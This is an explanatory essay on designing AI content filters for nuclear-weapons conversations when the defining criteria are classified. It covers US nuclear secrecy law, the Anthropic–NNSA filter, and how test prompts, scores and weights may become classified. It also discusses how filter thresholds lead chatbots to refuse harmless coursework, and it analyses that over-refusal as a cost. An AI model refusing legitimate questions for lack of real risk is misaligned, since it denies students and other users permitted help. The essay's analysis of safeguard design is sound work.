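# Building AI content filters when the defining criteria are classified

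## Nuclear secrecy law and who knows what

An AI content filter is a program that labels conversations between people and an AI model, most simply as concerning or benign. Companies that run chatbots use filters to catch requests for help with weapons or other serious harm while letting ordinary questions through. Nuclear weapons are an unusual case because federal officials in the United States decide which nuclear facts are classified (kept secret by law or executive order) and record many of those decisions in documents that are also secret. Engineers therefore have to build nuclear filters without being allowed to read many of the criteria that define what is classified.

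Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares its nuclear filter to the spam filter in an email account. Two numbers describe how well such a filter works. The detection rate is the share of concerning conversations that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. If a library tests a filter for messages from people planning to steal rare books, and the filter flags 45 of 50 concerning messages and 19 of 950 harmless ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. Neither number means much alone, since a filter that flagged every message would have a perfect detection rate and be useless. Calculating either number requires knowing the right label for each test message. A librarian can supply those labels for book theft, but for nuclear weapons they may depend on classified documents.

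The main documented case is a filter that Anthropic announced in August 2025 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile and for nonproliferation. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), NNSA developed a list of indicators during a year of red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it behave badly. The list is separate from the government's underlying criteria, which are classified. Anthropic says NNSA developed the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company's team. This wording suggests that the list is controlled but unclassified material, which is not secret but has limits on who may receive it. The filter's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how well the list reflects the classified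 criteria.

### Restricted Data

Physicists started keeping nuclear secrets before the government asked them to. Arvin Quist recounts in the chapter *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* how scientists in the United States withheld a paper in 1940 on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, a measurement that looked routine. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and dropped graphite as a reactor material for the rest of the war.

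Congress ran into the same difficulty when it wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. An early draft would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information", but legislators found it hard to draw a boundary between the two, and the final Act covered both. It created a category called Restricted Data, which took in nearly all nuclear information. The category included all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to produce power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release.

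By 1954 American industry wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology abroad. Congress replaced the 1946 Act but made only small changes to the definition of Restricted Data, explicitly adding weapon design and replacing "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. The test for release changed more. The 1946 Act let the Commission declassify only what it could publish without "adversely affecting" the common defense and security, while the 1954 Act let it declassify what it could publish without "undue risk", which leaves much more room for judgment. That test is still in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, along with a duty to keep Restricted Data under continuous review. The Department of Energy has since inherited the Commission's authority over nuclear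 secrets.

The 1954 Act also allowed officials to create a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its confusing name. It consists mainly of information about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as how many the armed forces have and where they store them, that the energy and defense authorities have jointly removed from the Restricted Data category. The category was created for an administrative reason. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a booklet for government staff who review documents, explains that the 1946 Act did not distinguish between designing a weapon and using one. Military personnel who only stored or maintained weapons therefore needed the full nuclear clearance, and they changed posts too often for the paperwork to keep up.

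Executive orders govern most other classified U.S. information, which officials call National Security Information. The comparison below draws on the Department of Energy's booklet and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| | Restricted Data | Formerly Restricted Data | National Security Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | Atomic Energy Act | Executive order |
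| How it becomes secret | By falling within the statutory definition | By transfer out of Restricted Data | By an official's decision |
| Who can declassify the information | Department of Energy | Departments of Energy and Defense, jointly | The agency that originated it |
| Automatic declassification | None | None | On a set date or event, unless exempt |

Access depends on the level of secrecy as well as the category. Outside the Department of Defense, reading Restricted Data at the Top Secret or Secret level requires a "Q" clearance, which involves a full background investigation. An "L" clearance, based on lighter agency and credit checks, is enough for Restricted Data marked Confidential, the lowest level. Defense Department staff can read Restricted Data with their final military clearances if they need it for their work. Formerly Restricted Data normally requires only the same clearance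 as an ordinary national security secret of the same level. A software engineer with no clearance cannot read any of this information, even if a single secret fact might help in tuning a filter.

### Secret from birth

Information covered by executive order becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data needs no such decision. As Quist explains, anything within the statutory definition is classified from the moment it comes into existence, whoever thought of it, and the government's power is to release it. Such information is therefore called "born classified" or "born secret". The rationale is that a new nuclear discovery might be too consequential to leave uncontrolled until an official has looked at it. A private person may work out such information without breaking the Act, but it is an offence to pass it to people who aren't authorized to receive it.

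Current regulations soften the doctrine. New information within the definition is only presumed classified until the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification has ruled on it. The eCFR requires the director to consider whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help a state or terrorists obtain a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director must not classify it. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can rule on privately generated information, and the ruling must be in writing with a public notice. Quist dates the first such ruling, on a laser method of separating isotopes, to June 2001. He also doubts that the significant-doubt rule fits the statute, because it gives officials discretion over classification that Congress seems to have kept for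 itself.

The doctrine has had one real test in court, which settled little. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a writer who had worked from interviews and open sources. The government argued that most of the sensitive content was not publicly available, and that the article would combine scattered information into a fuller account than any in print. The judge granted a preliminary injunction. Then another publication printed essentially the same information, the government dropped the case, and no higher court reviewed the decision.

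In the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the Department of Energy maintained that the Atomic Energy Act had been an effective legal mechanism. Representative Paul McCloskey answered that it had not suppressed the information. McCloskey had the stronger argument on secrecy, although the injunction shows that a judge will act on the doctrine before publication. The committee also criticized the government for filing public statements in which its own experts confirmed that Morland's article was broadly right. Department rules forbade weapons experts from publicly confirming or denying the accuracy of such articles. The people best able to correct a mistaken account of a weapon therefore may not do so in public.

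Whether the doctrine applies to AI is unsettled. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that a model which assembles weapons information from public sources may communicate Restricted Data even though nobody leaked anything. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and users can extract such information from them, the weights might be born secret. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can block certain answers, perhaps only its answers would be born secret. On this view, a filter affects a company's legal position as well as its safety record.

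Zhang and Henderson see a high chance of liability, but the precedent is too weak to support that estimate. The only precedent is a preliminary injunction that never became final, and the criminal provisions require either intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. As Zhang and Henderson read the case, though, the *Progressive* judge more or less inferred "reason to believe" from how dangerous the information was. The requirement would therefore offer little protection to a company that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from its own models.

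### Classification guides

A statute that covers "all data" about weapons is too broad to help a reviewer judge a particular sentence, so reviewers use classification guides. The eCFR defines a classification guide as a written record of detailed instructions on whether specific information is classified and, if so, at what level and in what category. A trained reviewer finds the entry that matches the document and marks the document accordingly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review Final Report* (2022) reports that one office held 128 guides. Of those, 88 contained a total of 3,374 separate topics on information classified under executive order, not counting entries on Restricted Data.

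An invented example shows why a classification guide may itself have to be secret. A bakery protects its bread recipe with a guide that has three entries. The bakery's use of rye flour is open to anyone, the dough's resting time is Secret, and the fact that resting time affects the bread is Confidential. A rival who obtained the guide would not learn the resting time, but would know to experiment with it.

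The U.S. Department of Energy gave a similar reason for withholding part of a real guide from a public records request. It said release would expose the methodology for protecting the information and help terrorists get around it. Greenewald (2015), in *Weapons Classification Guide*, published a guide dated April 1960 after a request that took about eight years. Much of the guide remained classified even though it was by then more than 45 years old.

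### The public side of the line

Nuclear science as a whole is not secret. In its 2018 booklet, the U.S. Department of Energy states that it has declassified all information on the design and operation of commercial, test and research reactors. It warns reviewers about a few exceptions, including security measures, classified experiments in those reactors, and comparisons with naval propulsion reactors. Nearly everything about naval propulsion is potentially classified.

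Under the regulations in the eCFR, officials should presume that information in fourteen areas is unclassified. These areas extend well beyond reactors and include basic physics and chemistry, medicine, uranium ore, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and anything that relates only to public health or the environment. Officials should presume that information in six other areas, including detailed weapon designs, is classified.

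Nuclear secrecy law often makes part of a subject secret and leaves the rest open. General descriptions of how plants produce nuclear materials are presumptively open, while details of the critical steps are presumptively secret. Civilian fuel-cycle information is open, except for uranium enrichment technology. An AI company can read these presumptions, but it can't look up the point at which a general description becomes a critical detail, and the hardest cases for a filter are near that point. If the company guesses too broadly, a model might refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework, as Anthropic points out.

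Secrecy is also an imperfect guide to danger. The number of bombs in a long-retired stockpile can be classified even though it wouldn't help anyone build one. But a long series of questions about public facts may add up to something that worries a weapons specialist, which was the government's complaint about Morland's article. An indicator list copied from the secrecy rules would therefore miss some dangerous conversations and flag some harmless ones.

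Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1980 and 1981 to let regulators and the Department of Energy restrict some nuclear information that is not classified, such as security arrangements at civilian plants. The U.S. Department of Defense (2020) covers one such category, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, in its handbook chapter on nuclear secrecy. American officials therefore already had a way to share documents with selected outsiders without making them public.

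### A gap with three sides

NNSA's cleared specialists can read the guides and recognize dangerous technical details, but they do not have free access to what people type into Claude. Anthropic holds those conversations and owes its users privacy. In FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, a company spokesperson said the more than 300 prompts used to test the filter were synthetic for that reason. Anthropic described bridging this divide between agency and company as harder than the technical work. Academics, journalists and rival companies' customers have neither the guides nor the conversations, so they can read a published detection rate but cannot check the labels behind it or judge whether the test resembled real use.

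Suppose NNSA's list omits a topic that matters. Anthropic's engineers have access to the conversations about it but no reason to look at them. An NNSA specialist would see the problem at once, but the conversations never reach NNSA. The filter still scores well because the test cases are written from the same list and also omit the topic.

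## What becomes classified when a filter is built and tested

Anthropic and NNSA had to exchange material to build their filter, though they could not share everything. NNSA supplied example prompts, Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test cases, and NNSA staff checked whether the filter's labels matched the expected ones. Any item in such an exchange might be classified, including items the company wrote, and engineers without clearances may not be able to tell when they have produced classified material.

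10 CFR Part 1045, published online as the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), distinguishes information (the facts themselves) from matter (anything physical or electronic that carries them). Matter is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information. Test prompts, spreadsheets of scores and files of model weights all count as matter. The regulation applies to any person, including a corporation, who generates material that may contain Restricted Data, the statutory category of nuclear secrets. But the Department of Energy's public list of its classification rules, *Statutes, Regulations, and Directives for Classification Program*, has no entry on AI, so anyone building a filter has to reason from rules that officials wrote with documents in mind.

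### Prompts, answers, error reports and scores

A question can reveal classified information without stating it. In the invented bakery, the dough's resting time is Secret and the fact that resting time affects the bread is Confidential. If the bakery's expert writes a test prompt asking how a longer rest would change the loaf, the prompt reveals the Confidential fact even though it gives no resting time. Prompts from weapons specialists carry the same risk, because specialists know which questions are worth asking. Under the regulation, they must protect a draft that may contain Restricted Data at the highest classification level it might warrant. A trained reviewer, called a derivative classifier, must check the draft before it leaves the group that produced it, or once the group has kept it for more than 180 days.

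A model's answers in a government test need the same review. If no classification guide covers an answer, the reviewer must refer the question to the director of the department's Office of Classification. The director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance applies and 90 days to report any new ruling. Until then, staff must treat the answer as at least Secret, which could keep it from the engineers for three months.

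Error reports list the cases that the filter labeled wrongly. Engineers would most like to know why each label was wrong, but that explanation is the part most likely to draw on a secret guide. Agencies must limit even an unclassified report to people who need it if it contains topics from the department's guides. The regulation lets authors move the secret portion into a classified addendum and share the rest. Engineers would then learn that the filter missed case 212 but not why, because the explanation would stay in the facility, so they might fix that case without fixing the underlying weakness.

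A single summary score is the easiest result to release. Scores for separate topics can hint at which topics matter. The regulation forbids classifying information to conceal inefficiency or error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so officials may not withhold a poor score merely because it would embarrass them or a company. No public rule specifies how detailed a score can be before it reveals a secret.

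### When public facts become secret together

Unclassified facts can add up to a classified whole in two ways. In classification by association, two or more facts together reveal a secret. If the bakery's website gives the hour when staff mix the dough, and an oven supplier's brochure gives the hour when baking starts, a reader with both can work out the resting time. In classification by compilation, the quantity, selection or arrangement of many pieces makes them sensitive. Ten years of job advertisements and repair invoices might reveal the bakery's whole process even if no single page reveals much of it.

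A derivative classifier may classify an association, but classifying a compilation requires an existing guide entry or a ruling by a senior official, usually the director. Reviewers never mark the individual paragraphs of a compilation as classified or unclassified, because it is the collection as a whole that is classified. A company whose 500 test prompts became classified this way could not tell from the markings which ones to remove. Sets chosen by experts are especially at risk of this, since choosing 50 public topics out of 5,000 reveals the experts' judgment about which ones matter.

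Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a nuclear filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could recite a weapon design, but it is weaker as an account of what might be classified. Public writing can contain classified information, because a leak does not declassify anything, and a model trained on that writing may have absorbed some of it. A model can also combine individually open facts into a compilation that might be classified. A reader without a clearance usually can't judge whether the result would be correct or of any use to a weapons program.

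### Why an official "yes" can disclose a secret

In February 1979 an editor at *The Progressive* sent the Department of Energy a draft of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. A truthful reply would have helped a foreign weapons program, because if five accounts of a design are circulating and an official confirms one, readers can ignore the other four.

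The ban on such replies is still in force. The eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data* applies it to replies about the classification status of published information as well as its accuracy, even when cleared people only suspect that the information is Restricted Data. If a leak is authoritative or credible enough, officials will consider declassifying the information.

The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that helps an uncleared person find classified information or confirm that it is secret or accurate. Cleared staff may read and collect public articles on a subject such as uranium centrifuges, but they may not limit the collection to articles that contain secrets or mark which part of an article is right. Declining to answer can also be a comment, because an official who answers nine questions and says "no comment"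 to the tenth has shown which question involves a secret. The bulletin therefore suggests a standard refusal for the whole subject.

An expert's label on a test case is much like an annotation. Labeling an answer "correct" would confirm any secret it contained. Labeling a conversation "concerning" reveals less, because a person planning a weapon may receive a wrong answer and a student may receive a right one. Experts who label cases for a company should therefore judge the conversation as a whole without saying whether it is accurate. This protects the secret, but engineers then can't tell whether the model produced something dangerous or only something that sounded dangerous.

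The same reasoning applies to a filter that blocks answers. If it blocked exactly the questions that touched on secrets, users would get the selective "no comment" that the bulletin warns against. A filter that covers a wider subject reveals less, but it also blocks more harmless questions.

It is unclear whether the policy covers private feedback on invented prompts, because the bulletin concerns published material and a test case passed between NNSA and a company has not been published. One provision fits the collaboration fairly well. It allows an employee whose job includes talking to an uncleared technical expert to comment on a classified subject area if the employee knows that the specific information is unclassified. NNSA staff could use this provision to discuss much of a filter's performance, but it would not help with cases near the boundary between classified and unclassified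 information, where they can be least sure.

### The *Progressive* case

The editor's request for verification led to the lawsuit. Two senior officials concluded that much of the article was Restricted Data, and one of them offered to help the magazine rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

The defendants argued that Morland had used only material that any diligent person could find, and that other countries already had the information or could get it. They also said that a court should not stop publication in peacetime based on conjecture, and that the public needed to see how little protection secrecy gave. The government replied that a court should ask what practical difference the article would make, even if parts of it had appeared before. The physicist Hans Bethe, whose own writing on the hydrogen bomb the defense had used as a source, supported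 the government, stating that the public literature did not contain the draft's design concepts.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He found that the article contained concepts missing from public sources, and credited Morland's skill in recognizing relevant facts and asking the right questions. Warren wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry, but that it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

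That comparison would favor the government in almost any nuclear case, whatever the evidence about the article. The evidence was also thin. Warren ruled from written statements and declined to appoint independent experts, saying they would only add to the conflicting opinions. An appeal might have tested both points, but the case ended on October 1 with a bare dismissal by the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's reference entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

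Most encounters between private inventors and nuclear secrecy have been quieter. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), in the Federation of American Scientists newsletter Secrecy News, reported that the owners of a laser enrichment process did not object when the department classified parts of it in 2001. It also noted that no court had tested whether the power was constitutional. Secrecy News later identified earlier cases, including a private company's laser fusion work in the 1970s, and distinguished those companies, which had invented something new, from Morland, who had described secrets the government already held.

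### Whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data

An AI model could reconstruct a design detail that is already in a secret guide, or it could work out something that no official has considered. The case for calling the first kind of answer Restricted Data is fairly strong, because the statutory definition does not depend on where the data came from. Zhang and Henderson, who argue that such answers could be Restricted Data, also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976, and say that the government classified his work. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate a suspect model's answers.

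There are serious counterarguments. Only the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Energy can rule on privately generated information, and they could not rule on every chatbot answer. The First Amendment is another obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), who favor restricting dangerous AI, nonetheless conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that it probably protects text that people create with a language model. They do not discuss Restricted Data in AI answers, but they do consider a scheme for classifying AI research. The government would have to convince a court that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

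Much depends on whether the government can ban the information itself or only punish a particular use of it. A model's answer that accurately repeats an existing nuclear secret probably meets the definition of Restricted Data, but it is much less certain that a court would penalize the company that produced the answer. If an answer contains a new discovery, even its classification is in doubt until an official rules on it.

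A testing agreement with the government could change which rules apply. The rules for privately generated information cover people who are not working under a government contract, but the regulation's definition of a contractor includes some people who have signed other kinds of agreement with the government. If a company generates test answers for NNSA, the government could argue that the answers are not private, in which case an ordinary derivative classifier could mark them secret. The company's lawyers would want to settle this question before the first test.

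Zhang and Henderson doubt that secrecy is the right tool in the long run. They suggest that if an average person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on intervening at later stages of weapons development.

### Three ways to train a filter

The hardest object to assess is the filter itself. Training adjusts a filter's weights until its labels match those on a set of examples. The weights can retain traces of the examples, though they do not store them as documents. An unusual example may affect the weights in a way that no other example does, so the finished filter behaves differently from one trained without it. Even a filter that retains no individual example has learned the boundary between concerning and benign content. If secret criteria determined that boundary, the weights might "reveal" classified information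 in the regulation's sense. There is no public rule for deciding whether they do.

One option is to accept this risk and keep the filter in a secure facility. The nearest precedent is a Pentagon plan, described in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, for companies to train copies of their models in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, while company staff would see it rarely and only with clearances. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warns in Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* that even then, a model shared across the department might give staff information above their clearance.

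A nuclear content filter inside a secure facility could learn from the best examples the government has. Checking ordinary chatbot traffic, though, would require sending users' conversations into the facility, which is the privacy problem that led Anthropic to use synthetic prompts. The filter's labels would also have to leave the facility. Each label would be a small official judgment based on classified criteria, and many of them together could disclose the information the facility was built to protect.

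A second design would train the filter on secret material and then release it to the company. The company could then apply the government's knowledge to its users' conversations, but its uncleared engineers would have weights that may contain Restricted Data. Before release, the department would have to conclude that the weights reveal nothing classified, and it has published no method for doing so. A mistake could be permanent if the company or a thief copied the weights. If the government demanded the weights back, the company would have a weak constitutional argument for keeping them. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, although they treat the law on software as unsettled.

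Anthropic took a third approach and trained its filter only on material it was allowed to have. Its engineers could inspect the filter, run it on their own servers and correct it without asking the government to review each version. The drawback is that the secret criteria shape the filter only through NNSA's indicator list, the example prompts and the agency's feedback. Part of the classification problem also remains, because a long series of corrections from cleared experts could become classified as a compilation.

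For a filter that reads ordinary conversations, a company can adopt only the third design without a new government procedure. Secret examples are still useful if the government keeps them for testing and never trains on them, since testing affects the weights only if someone uses the results to retrain the filter. The second design would become attractive only if researchers found a convincing way to show that nobody could learn more about the training data from the weights than the government is willing to publish.

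### The reviewer without a clearance

Even a filter trained only on shareable material can lead a reviewer to classified information. Suppose it flags a conversation, and a company reviewer finds that the model has described a process in more detail than any textbook the reviewer knows. The description may be wrong, come from a source the reviewer hasn't read, or be classified. The reviewer can't check the secret guide, and emailing the text to a contact at NNSA would send possibly classified information over an ordinary network.

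Government staff have instructions for similar situations. The U.S. Department of Energy tells users of its 2018 booklet that the keyword lists will not help them determine what is classified, and to refer doubtful documents to a qualified reviewer. Under the no-comment bulletin, a cleared employee who finds a document online that is marked as classified must not save or email it, and must report it by secure means. A chatbot company can't fully comply with the bulletin's rules, since its systems have probably saved the conversation before anyone reads it.

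The closest rule for outsiders covers a different group, researchers who receive department grants for health studies. Under the rule, as reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw, grantees who think they have produced classified information may give it only to the director of the Office of Classification. They may not show it even to their usual department contacts.

An AI company could adopt a similar procedure. The reviewer would stop copying the text, limit access to those who had already seen it and, without describing the contents, ask the Office of Classification for a secure way to submit it. The no-comment bulletin allows officials to give the result of a review to the person who submitted the document. But the public rules don't specify what the company should do with server logs, backups and any training set that already contains the answer. Zhang and Henderson note that a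 handful of large AI companies may be able to manage through informal government contacts. They argue that smaller developers need a clear process for reaching the government.

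## Writing an indicator list that people without clearances can use

An indicator list gives engineers who can't read the classification guides something to build a filter from. It identifies topics and technical details that suggest a conversation may concern weapons development. The agency that writes the list has to hint at classified information without stating it, and a more specific list reveals more of that information.

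An indicator list can name a subject and leave out the classified fact. A bakery, for example, could tell its shop staff to pass any question about timing to the manager, without telling them that the dough's resting time is the secret. The list can also define the subject more broadly than the secret, so that readers can't tell which part is sensitive. UCOR, a Department of Energy contractor, takes this broad approach in *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, which defines a classified subject area as any area for which classification guidance exists and requires a trained reviewer to check even the unclassified material in it.

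### The Department of Energy's public word list

The best public precedent is the U.S. Department of Energy's booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List*, which has editions from July 2005 and August 2018. The department still had a web page for it in May 2026. The department produced the booklet because government files held elsewhere also contain nuclear secrets, often unmarked, and the staff who review those files for release are rarely nuclear specialists.

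In the *Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999* (Public Law 105-261), Congress barred agencies from declassifying old records under the executive order then in force until they had checked every page for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data. Agencies could skip this check only for records they had found "highly unlikely" to contain either. A year later, Public Law 106-65 extended the requirement to records that agencies had already judged suitable for release. The rule is still in force, under the U.S. Code section *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*.

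The booklet has three lists, and the U.S. Department of Energy gives different instructions for each. The first contains key words and phrases, each with the context in which it is sensitive. A few are so specific to weapons that a reviewer should refer any document containing them to the department. Most count only in context. The department gives the example of "barrier", which calls for referral in a passage about uranium production but not in one about physical security. The second list names sites and organizations, and the third names people who worked in the nuclear program. A reviewer who sees one of these names should be alert, and should refer the document if it also discusses a sensitive technology. The reviewer should also refer any document that the department or its predecessors wrote, whatever it contains.

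The explanatory pages show how to describe secret information by the form it takes in a document. The department illustrates how stockpile numbers appear in old files with sample sentences that have "xx" in place of the quantity and "19xx" in place of the year. Reviewers can learn what kind of sentence to look for without learning anything about the stockpile.

Context is harder to convey. A missile type may be public while the presence of its nuclear warhead at a particular base is secret, so only some sentences about the missile imply the secret. The department says that telling these cases apart requires its own staff, who have extensive training and experience. It also reports that many errors happen when a reviewer sees a listed word in the relevant context but wrongly decides that it isn't sensitive. It therefore asks reviewers only to recognize the subject and pass the document on,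 not to decide whether it is sensitive.

The government's training plan also distinguished recognizing a subject from knowing the secrets in it. Under the *Special Historical Records Review Plan (Supplement)* (2000), reviewers' basic training was a half-day seminar on recognizing nuclear subjects, which required no clearance. Reviewers of files likely to contain secrets had to pass a five-day course instead, which required a Q clearance or its equivalent. Officials evidently believed they could teach reviewers enough about recognizing these subjects to be useful in half a day without revealing any secrets.

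The plan also shows where this approach stops working. An agency that finds a nuclear secret in released files must report it on a form, and the completed form is as secret as the record because it identifies classified information that is in public view. An official can tell an uncleared colleague that weapons storage is a sensitive subject, but not which box on the open shelves contains a secret.

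### A hundred needless referrals

In the booklet's question-and-answer pages, the U.S. Department of Energy tells reviewers that there is no penalty for referring a harmless document, and that it would rather have a hundred needless referrals than one wrongful release. The department had printed the same rule, with the same "barrier" example, in 2005.

This preference implies a threshold. Suppose a needless referral is a loss of 1 and a wrongful release is a loss of 100, and let *p* be the chance that a document contains a secret. The average loss is 100*p* from releasing the document and 1 − *p* from referring it, since a referral is wasted only if the document contains no secret. Referral is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 1/101, or just under 1%. The hundred is probably a figure of speech, but it shows roughly how low the threshold is, so a reviewer who follows the rule should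 refer even a document that is 98% likely to contain no secret.

Secrets are so rare that even a 1% suspicion that a page contains one takes a good deal of evidence. Burr (2006), in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, reported that the department had surveyed more than 200 million pages of released records and withdrawn 6,640, or about one page in 30,000. To raise the chance that an average page is secret from that level to 1%, a listed word would have to be about 300 times as common on secret pages as on ordinary ones. Secrets were more common in some batches. The U.S. Department of Energy reported finding 574 secret pages in about 1.28 million, and Aftergood (2006), in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*, described a batch with 736 in 465,000. In that last batch, a word about six times as common on secret pages would have been enough. Agencies had already declassified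 all these records, and secrets are presumably more common in the unreleased files the booklet is mainly meant for.

Nobody has published the equivalent rate for a chatbot. If one conversation in a million were concerning, an indicator would have to be 10,000 times as common in concerning conversations as in the rest for a flagged conversation to have even a 1% chance of being concerning. A single word is unlikely to be that much more common.

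The 1% threshold suits an archive because an expert looks at the document next. The department tells reviewers who worry about denying information to the public that it will notify the agency if a document turns out to be harmless, and the agency can then release it. A mistaken referral takes some of an expert's time and delays a historian.

A chatbot that refuses to answer at the same threshold has no such second stage of expert review. Of 1,000 conversations that each have a 1% chance of being concerning, about 990 are harmless. An archive's expert would clear 990 harmless documents for the shelves, but the chatbot refuses 990 people, many of them perhaps students with coursework, and nobody tells them later that their questions were fine. The company can't simply add the archive's expert review, because NNSA's specialists don't have free access to user conversations.

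If refusing a student does ten times as much harm as a needless referral, and a miss does as much harm as before, the threshold rises from about 1% to 1/11, or about 9%. But the harm from a miss may differ. A chatbot's answer goes straight to the person who asked, whereas a secret page in an archive is harmless until an adversary finds it. A weapons effort also needs much more than answers. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI companies, argues in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that physical barriers and mature security frameworks substantially reduce the risk that AI adds to nuclear materials and facilities. The Forum has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about materials is sound. These considerations don't determine an exact number, but they suggest setting a low threshold for a second look and a higher one for refusal.

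The second look is only as good as the rules the expert follows. Burr found that Pentagon and Energy officials had blacked out Cold War missile totals, including the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, in charts that were already public. Four secretaries of defense had publicly reported such force levels in the 1960s and 1970s. Most of the 6,640 withdrawn pages involved Formerly Restricted Data, a category that includes old weapon numbers and locations. Finding each page cost about $3,300. A filter built from the same rules would flag a question about 1960s missile numbers.

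### What is public about NNSA's list

NNSA based its shareable list for Anthropic on its year of red-teaming, which Anthropic says took place in a secure environment. The list covers topics and technical details and is meant to separate conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

Starting from tests rather than the classification guides lets testers see which subjects a model handles well enough to worry about. But it also ties the list to the models that NNSA tested. If a 2024 model gave useless answers on some subject, testers had less reason to list that subject, and a later model might give better answers.

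Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published the list's entries or said how many there are or whether they are words, topics or longer descriptions. Outsiders don't know who approved the list for sharing, what handling rules came with it, or how much of the government's classified criteria it describes. Anthropic offers to share its resources with other leading AI companies, but it has not said which companies have taken the list or whether NNSA has revised it since August 2025.

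The 2018 booklet is a poor guide to what the list contains, because the booklet is meant to help the department find documents that contain secrets, while the list is meant to help NNSA and Anthropic find conversations that could help someone build a weapon. A scientist's name on an old memo is a fair hint that the memo discusses weapons work, but the same name in a chat most likely means someone is writing a history essay.

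### Broad or specific entries

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly concerning. More specific entries generally improve precision, but they also reveal more to a hostile reader. An invented case at the bakery shows both effects. The bakery's process has 20 steps, and the secret concerns one of them, resting the dough. Of 1,000 conversations with its chatbot, 10 come from rivals who want the recipe.

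| Entry on the bakery's list | Conversations flagged | Rivals caught | Precision | Steps a rival with the list must still investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dough preparation | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 10 |
| Timing of steps between mixing and baking | 60 | 9 | 15% | 4 |
| How long the dough rests | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1 |

The most specific entry is by far the best for customers, but it reveals to a rival the Confidential fact that resting matters. It also misses two rivals who asked about the secret indirectly.

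The bakery could try to hide the specific entry among decoys by listing three harmless steps in the same detail. A rival would again have four steps to investigate. But the filter would also flag customers who ask about the decoys. If 30 customers did, precision would fall from 80% to 20%, only slightly better than with the broader entry about timing. Decoys work best on subjects that few customers ask about, because they cause few false alarms.

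The department has already published its nuclear subject headings and key words, so NNSA could repeat any of them in a list without telling a foreign government anything new. The risk begins with entries more exact than the booklet's, which would also help most with difficult cases near the boundary. A long enough set of these entries would start to resemble a classification guide, and officials might have to classify it as a compilation.

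### Keywords, intent and detail

The booklet was meant for people reading paper files, and a word list was a sensible tool for them. Keywords are easy to check and explain, but they handle context poorly, as the "barrier" example shows. Anyone who reads the list also learns that somebody considers each technical term on it sensitive.

A language model can apply a longer description, so an agency can now write entries that would have been too vague for a computer search in 2005, including some that describe the person's apparent purpose. An entry such as "the user wants to hide a purchase from inspectors" contains no nuclear information, so NNSA could presumably publish it, and it would flag few students. But many conversations give no sign of purpose, and people who do state one may be joking, writing fiction or lying.

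Other entries can describe the level of detail. The bakery might flag any answer about dough that is more exact than the standard textbooks. Those textbooks are public, so the entry reveals only the general subject. It would let most coursework through, since that rarely goes beyond textbooks, though it might flag a doctoral student's work. It would also flag detailed nonsense as well as fact, because an engineer without a clearance can't tell them apart. That is tolerable if flagged answers get a second look, but much less so if they are refused.

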